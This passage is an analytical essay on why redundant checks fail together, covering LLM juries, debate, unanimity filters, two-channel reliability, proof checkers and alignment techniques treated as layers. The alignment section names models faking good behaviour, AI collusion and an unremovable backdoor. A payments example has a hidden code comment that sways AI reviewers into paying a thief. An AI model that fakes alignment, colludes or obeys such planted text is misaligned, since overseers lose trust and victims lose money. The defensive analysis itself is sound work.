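A panel of different models can also remove mistakes that only one of them makes, but not those that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best vote among three small models was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%.

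*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found a much larger benefit. Four models from different families each solved the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest once, and their most common answer was right 70% of the time. Thirty-two samples from one of the four, Qwen3-235B, reached only 43.3%. When Liu matched them for size and average accuracy, panels of different models still beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points, so the benefit did not come just from adding better models.

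The errors of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than among Kohli's judges on MNLI. By Kohli's formula, four such models are worth only 1.7 votes. The important difference is that the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a short list, so if two are right and two are wrong in different ways, the right answer wins with two votes. Kohli's formula cannot account for this because it is based on φ.

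If all four models are wrong on the same 10% of questions, and each independently gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s, they will all give that answer on 0.1 × s⁴ of all questions. That is 0.6% if s = 0.5 and 6.6% if s = 0.9. Liu found that all four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the contest problems, 3.0% of the questions in GPQA (a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science) and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

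Liu's comparison is also more favourable to panels than Kohli's, because its baseline is repeated samples from one model instead of the best member of the panel. Liu concedes that voting does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in strength.

Panels can also help when judges give marks. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which three models' pooled marks agreed with experts' marks more closely than the best single model's did. The gain was as much as 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judges had the full grading context, and if one was too strict and another too lenient, their errors could partly cancel out. Two wrong votes for the same label cannot cancel out, and pooling marks would not help if all three judges were too lenient.

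### Weighting the votes

If some judges are more accurate or more independent than others, it makes sense to give them more weight. Kohli tried three ways of doing this:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
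| Weighted by correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Like maximum likelihood voting, weighting by accuracy helps most when the judges differ a lot in reliability, and it cannot correct a mistake that the better judges share. It made almost no difference here because the judges were about equally accurate and so had similar weights. On MNLI, the best was right 71.8% of the time and the worst 64.4%.

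A voter can instead use each model's confidence in its answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which weighting votes by calibrated confidence did slightly better than weighting them equally. But Althoubi tested votes among samples from a single model, across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat a simple majority after correction for the number of comparisons. With reasoning switched on, answers given a higher probability were more likely to be wrong.

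The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates the judges' reliability without needing the correct answers. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and treats that guess as correct to calculate how often each judge gives each label for each answer. It then uses these rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This can correct for one judge's bias toward "contradiction". But if six of the nine judges share that bias, the method will tend to treat their answer as correct and underrate the three judges who were right.

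Dawid–Skene assumes that the judges vote independently, given the correct answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case in which this assumption leads the method to assign near-certain probability to the wrong label, even when every judge's accuracy is known exactly. The paper proposes modelling how strongly pairs of judges agree, so that two judges who nearly always vote together count for less than two independent ones. This can stop a large group of similar judges from outvoting a few dissimilar ones, but it needs enough data to estimate the correlations, and it still fails if the dissimilar judges make the same mistake as the group.

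Kohli's correlation weights closed 21% of the gap between the real panel and independent voting on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli therefore considers them unstable and concludes that the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. Dawid–Skene achieved that on AlphaNLI, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Hossain and colleagues tested two filters that use shared errors to decide which verdicts to trust. On eight sets of factual claims, neither filter was more precise than a simple majority.

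Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from 2.2 effective votes is stronger than the data support. The experiment shows only that the methods it tested could not find the right answers. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so a perfect rule for choosing among the judges' answers would reach 94.9% accuracy, slightly above the prediction for independent voting.

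Choosing different judges may help more than reweighting their votes. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges for a task and replaced one or two of them to make the panel's vote as accurate as possible. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points, even though the new judges were individually less accurate. The researchers chose and evaluated these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

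### Debating before the vote

In multi-agent debate, the models read one another's answers and reasons and may change their own before they vote. This can remove an error if one model has a good argument and the others recognise it, but if all the models share a misconception, none of them will make that argument.

Some of the gains researchers have credited to debate come from asking several times. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), a single Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 72.1% accuracy across several benchmarks, and a majority vote without debate averaged 76.9%. The paper concludes that voting accounts for most of the gain from debate.

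*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories. In one, debate can beat voting under certain conditions because each model learns something from the others' answers. In the other, the models give every answer they see equal weight, and debate does not change the expected share of correct answers.

Suppose three of five models are right, and in each round every model copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. The expected number of right answers stays at three, but the group eventually becomes unanimous, with a 40% chance of agreeing on a wrong answer. A majority vote before the first round would have given the right answer. Debate of this kind also makes unanimity much less informative, because the models end up agreeing whether or not they are right. Debate can do better only if the models are more likely to copy a right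 answer than a wrong one.

Experiments suggest that debate between models does not always improve accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that majority votes on a test of common-sense questions were always less accurate after debate than before it. In *SLMJury*, every debating group did worse than its strongest member did alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 points. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports a small gain from a more elaborate system, in which different models debate and a weighted vote settles the remaining disagreements. The system answered 54.04% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 52.53% for a simple majority of independent models. These percentages fit 107 and 104 correct answers out of 198, so the difference may be only three questions.

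### Stopping when the judges disagree

A panel can accept only unanimous answers and pass the rest to a person or a better system. Similarly, a pair of shutdown channels takes the safe action whenever the two disagree. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests such a rule for database queries written by language models, accepting a query only if every judge approves it.

On 1,000 MNLI items, Kohli's panel gave 280 wrong verdicts. The judges disagreed on 251 of these, so a perfect reviewer who checked every disputed item would have removed 90% of the errors. However, the reviewer would have had to check 681 items, and the 29 unanimous errors would have remained.

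Liu's panel did much better on mathematics. All four models agreed on 85% of a set of 500 problems, and they were right on 99.5% of these. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Some of the unanimous errors came from shared conventions, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. Liu also reduced the number of answers needed by asking two models first and the other two only if the first two disagreed. This used an average of 2.2 answers per problem on the set of 500 and was about as accurate as always asking all four.

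The value of unanimity also depends on how hard the questions are. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth, written to be difficult for experts, 79% were wrong. A threshold for accepting answers could therefore work on ordinary questions but be dangerous on the hardest ones.

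*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a condition for trusting a model's agreement with itself. If the model's wrong answers are split evenly between two alternatives, any answer it gives more than half the time must be right. With three alternatives, the threshold falls to a third. If all the errors are the same wrong answer, no agreement below 100% is enough. In practice, the errors were closer to this last case, and agreement typically had to exceed 67% to 75%.

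A system can also challenge a unanimous answer by asking the question again with retrieved evidence against that answer. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that, on the medical questions, this changed the verdict in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been right. Suppose that 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and that the test overturns 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. It would flag 27 wrong answers and 35 right ones, and miss the other 107 wrong answers. A changed verdict is therefore a reason to review an answer, but an unchanged one is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

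## Checking a complex component with a simpler or different one

Two language models may fail on the same question because it is hard for both. A checker that works differently may avoid this, especially if it is simple enough that it might contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that such a checker also makes the reliability of the whole system easier to calculate.

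### A channel that may be perfect

The idea came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British reactor with a computer-based primary protection system and a hardwired secondary one. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no faults. It only had to keep failures to at most one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system did much less and was much simpler, so engineers might have been able to claim that its design had no faults.

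Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can shut the reactor down. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

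P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

Multiplying is valid here because pB is the probability that B contains a fault, not the probability that it fails on a particular demand. If A fails, the demand was probably hard, so an imperfect B is more likely to fail too. But a hard demand does not make B more likely to contain a fault. The bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so hard demands cannot make the result worse.

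In a hypothetical fleet of 100 reactors, the A channels are identical and the B channels are designed separately. Each A channel fails on one demand in 1,000. Ninety-nine of the B channels are perfect, and the other fails on exactly the same demands as A. The average failure probability of a B channel is therefore 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by A's failure probability gives 10⁻⁸, but both channels fail together with an average probability of 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times higher, because B never fails unless A does. Multiplying pA, A's failure probability (0.001), by pB, the probability that a B channel is imperfect (0.01), gives the correct 10⁻⁵.

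The result is an average, though. In 99 of these reactors the two channels never fail together, and in the other one they fail together on one demand in 1,000. An operator does not know which kind they have.

### Doubts about both channels

Engineers can estimate pA, down to about 10⁻⁴, by testing A on random demands that arrive as often as they would in real use. The value of pB is closer to a degree of belief, which depends on how simple B is, how thoroughly engineers have verified it and whether it has passed every test, since a single failure would show that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for pB, but concede that nobody had experience estimating such probabilities.

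The two estimates may also depend on each other. If A fails a test, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and so trust B less too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, C, the probability of a fault that affects both channels, such as a mistaken requirement or a broken shared sensor. They assume that such a fault always makes the system fail, so the bound becomes

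C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

If C is 10⁻⁵ in the earlier example, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels until pA and pB are each 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no figure below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so improving the channels further would hardly help the safety case.

Littlewood and Rushby also describe a rule that Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, which avoids C. Someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule works even if the two beliefs are related, but it puts no limit on how unreliable the system might be in the remaining 15% of cases.

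### Choosing what to monitor

An aircraft can't stop in flight when something goes wrong. Its designers may instead let a complex component do the work while a simple monitor raises an alarm if the component violates some safety property. Two Airbus incidents that Littlewood and Rushby discuss show how much the choice of property matters.

In February 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one in charge could not send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The independent alarm therefore depended on the aircraft first recognising the failure that the alarm was meant to reveal.

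On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor on an A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft was in a series of stalls and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the displays while the pilots were trying to recover. It had worked as its designers specified, so a monitor that implemented the same specification without error would also have triggered the reset.

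Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check properties from the system's safety case, such as how much fuel should be in each tank, rather than the main component's detailed requirements. Those requirements may be wrong, and the main component usually meets them anyway.

### Checks that do not use a language model

Language models make mistakes, and some of the tools that check their output are much simpler than the models. A type checker, for example, examines a program without running it and rejects operations that make no sense, such as adding a date to a price. This check covers every possible input to the program, but the type checker will accept a program that adds two prices when it should subtract them.

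Tests can catch that mistake, much like the acceptance test in a recovery block. The code that compares actual results with expected ones may well be perfect, but a wrong program can still pass every test, as the AI-written programs with the circle fault did. If the same model wrote the program and the tests, the expected results may contain the same mistake.

A rule-based limit restricts what a model can do, for example by requiring a person's signature for any payment over £10,000. Such a rule may need only a few lines of code, so it could plausibly be perfect, provided the model cannot edit the rule or make payments another way. But the rule limits only the size of each mistake, so it would still allow any number of wrong payments of £9,000.

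The bound also requires pA, which is hard to estimate for a language model. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, proposed an estimation method for simpler models that sort inputs into classes. It combines how often different inputs arrive in use with evidence about how easily small changes to an input make the model misclassify it. They knew of only two earlier studies that explicitly accounted for real-world use when testing machine-learning components.

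An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing inputs that the model handles badly. A cautious engineer could then set pA to 1, so the bound becomes roughly C + pB. The safety case would rely entirely on the simple check and the absence of shared faults.

### What a proof checker settles

The strongest check for mathematics that doesn't rely on another model is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of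 the main results had a Lean version.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument, along with a construction that two other papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but was worried about the majority that Lean had not verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

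If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps and adds no assumptions, the formal statement is a theorem even if an unreliable model wrote the proof, unless Lean itself has a fault. A reader still has to check that the formal statement and its definitions express what the mathematician meant, because Lean cannot check this.

For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone forgets to exclude zero from the formal statement, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a "disproof" of the theorem. Such omissions are a practical problem. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, one participant complains that the mathematician Paul Erdős often left assumptions unstated, so the text alone doesn't determine the formal version of many of his problems.

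Lean may make misstatements more common among accepted results, because a misstated problem is often easier to solve. Suppose a model tries to prove 1,000 formal statements, 10 of which misstate the intended problem. It proves 10% of the 990 accurate statements, which are difficult research problems, and 90% of the misstated ones, which are easy because a condition is missing. Lean accepts 99 + 9 = 108 proofs, and nine of them, or about 8%, are proofs of misstated problems. A second proof checker would accept the same nine. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, Lean makes pB extremely small but does not reduce C.

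A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. Lean had therefore checked a different proof, and its acceptance did not confirm the original one.

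The researchers found similar differences in a much more important case. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean version of a solution to a famous problem about fluid motion. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result requires five, so it is weaker and does not verify the written estimate. GPT-6 Astra also identified this difference in about three and a half minutes, though the researchers had told it which lemma to examine. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

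This probably does not threaten the main result. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The difference matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate, which Lean has not checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text. Mathematicians can still check a particular translation.

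### Alignment techniques as safety layers

AI developers increasingly describe their safety techniques as layers of defence, each of which might stop a harm that the others miss. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether these layers would fail under the same conditions.

In an idealised calculation, ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 are safer than one that fails with probability 0.01, if the ten fail independently and a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. But if the ten always fail together, the probability is 0.1, which is worse than using the single technique. A shared condition that defeats all ten 1% of the time would be enough to cancel their advantage.

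Dung and Mai compare seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels to train a stronger model.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty.
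- Iterated amplification has a person split a task into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

The researchers then consider seven conditions that might defeat these techniques:

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
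| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
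| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |
| Developers cannot or will not accept the extra cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

The paper's text and table disagree on three of the unclear entries: Scientist AI on capabilities, and iterated amplification on faked behaviour and collusion.

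Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to current methods, but they share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai therefore consider relying on these three alone very risky. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two have mostly different weaknesses. Both still depend on good behaviour generalising to new situations. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a planted "backdoor", a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

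The table shows where to look for joint failures, but not how likely they are. Techniques that share a weakness may fail in different situations, as the programs with the cosine fault mostly did, and techniques with no listed weakness in common may still fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect new evidence to change it.

Another problem with the idealised multiplication is that most of these techniques are ways of training a model. Applying three of them to one model still produces a single model, not three barriers that each have a separate chance to stop a harmful action. A separate monitor or limit on the model's actions would be closer to a second channel, but Dung and Mai exclude such measures from their comparison.

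### A payments system, block by block

Preckshot's method for nuclear protection systems can show what several AI reviewers leave unprotected. In this invented example, a company asks a language model to change the code that pays its suppliers. Two models from other companies review the change, and the change goes live if both approve. The new code should deduct credit notes, which suppliers issue when they have charged too much, so it should pay £800 for a £1,000 invoice with a £200 credit note.

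The first step is to decide which parts of the system count as identical. Although the models come from different companies, which provides some of Preckshot's human diversity, their errors are too correlated to call the chance of one failure affecting all three "acceptably low". The cautious choice is to treat the models as identical and assume they fail together.

All three models receive the same request and description of the company's data. They were probably trained on similar material, and any misleading text in the code can influence all of them. A single script also sends the code to the reviewers and counts their approvals.

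The company has four other checks:

- A type checker enforces the company's special format for amounts of money.
- A replay runs the new code on last month's invoices and compares the results with the correct payments, for which staff deducted credit notes by hand.
- A payment rule blocks any payment that exceeds its invoice or goes to an account that is not on an approved list. It runs in a separate service that the models cannot change.
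- Each month, staff compare the company's records with statements from its suppliers.

The analyst now assumes that each shared element fails in a harmful way:

| Shared element | Assumed failure | What still catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Data description | It lists credits as positive numbers, but the database stores them as negative. Subtracting −£200 from £1,000 gives a payment of £1,200. | The replay, if last month included a credit note. Otherwise the payment rule, because £1,200 exceeds the invoice. |
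| Request | It asks for a deduction from "each" payment instead of the next one, so the supplier loses £200 every month. | Only the supplier's statement, after the second deduction. A replay of one month is too short to show the repetition. |
| Learned habits | All three models accept ordinary decimal arithmetic that introduces small rounding errors. | The type checker, because the code does not use the special format for money. |
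| Text in the code | A hidden comment persuades the reviewers to approve code that pays a thief. | The payment rule, because the thief's account is not on the list. |
| Approval script | It counts a missing review as an approval. | Nothing, unless the code also contains a mistake that another check can detect. |

The last row shows a vulnerability in the review process. The company could fix it by having a separate program block the code's release until two approvals are recorded. The second row shows a weakness in the timing of the checks, which replaying several months would correct.

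The replay and the payment rule also share an input, because both take invoice amounts from the company's database. If someone enters an invoice for £1,000 as £10,000, correct code will pay £10,000 and the rule will allow it. The logic works but the input is wrong, as with the two frozen sensors on Lufthansa flight 1829. The supplier's statement comes from outside the company, so it can reveal the error, but only after the payment.

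The analyst should also consider what happens if a check acts when nothing is wrong. The payment rule would block a legitimate payment that includes late-payment interest, since the total would exceed the invoice. Staff can release such a payment, so the error causes only a short delay. A rule that shut down all payments after one suspicious transaction could do much more damage.

Neither reviewing model catches anything in the table, because the analysis assumes that both fail when the writing model does. They can still find mistakes that only the writing model makes, possibly before the code goes live. A longer replay or a stricter approval script would change at least one of the five rows, but adding a third reviewer that reads the same request and data description would not change any of them.
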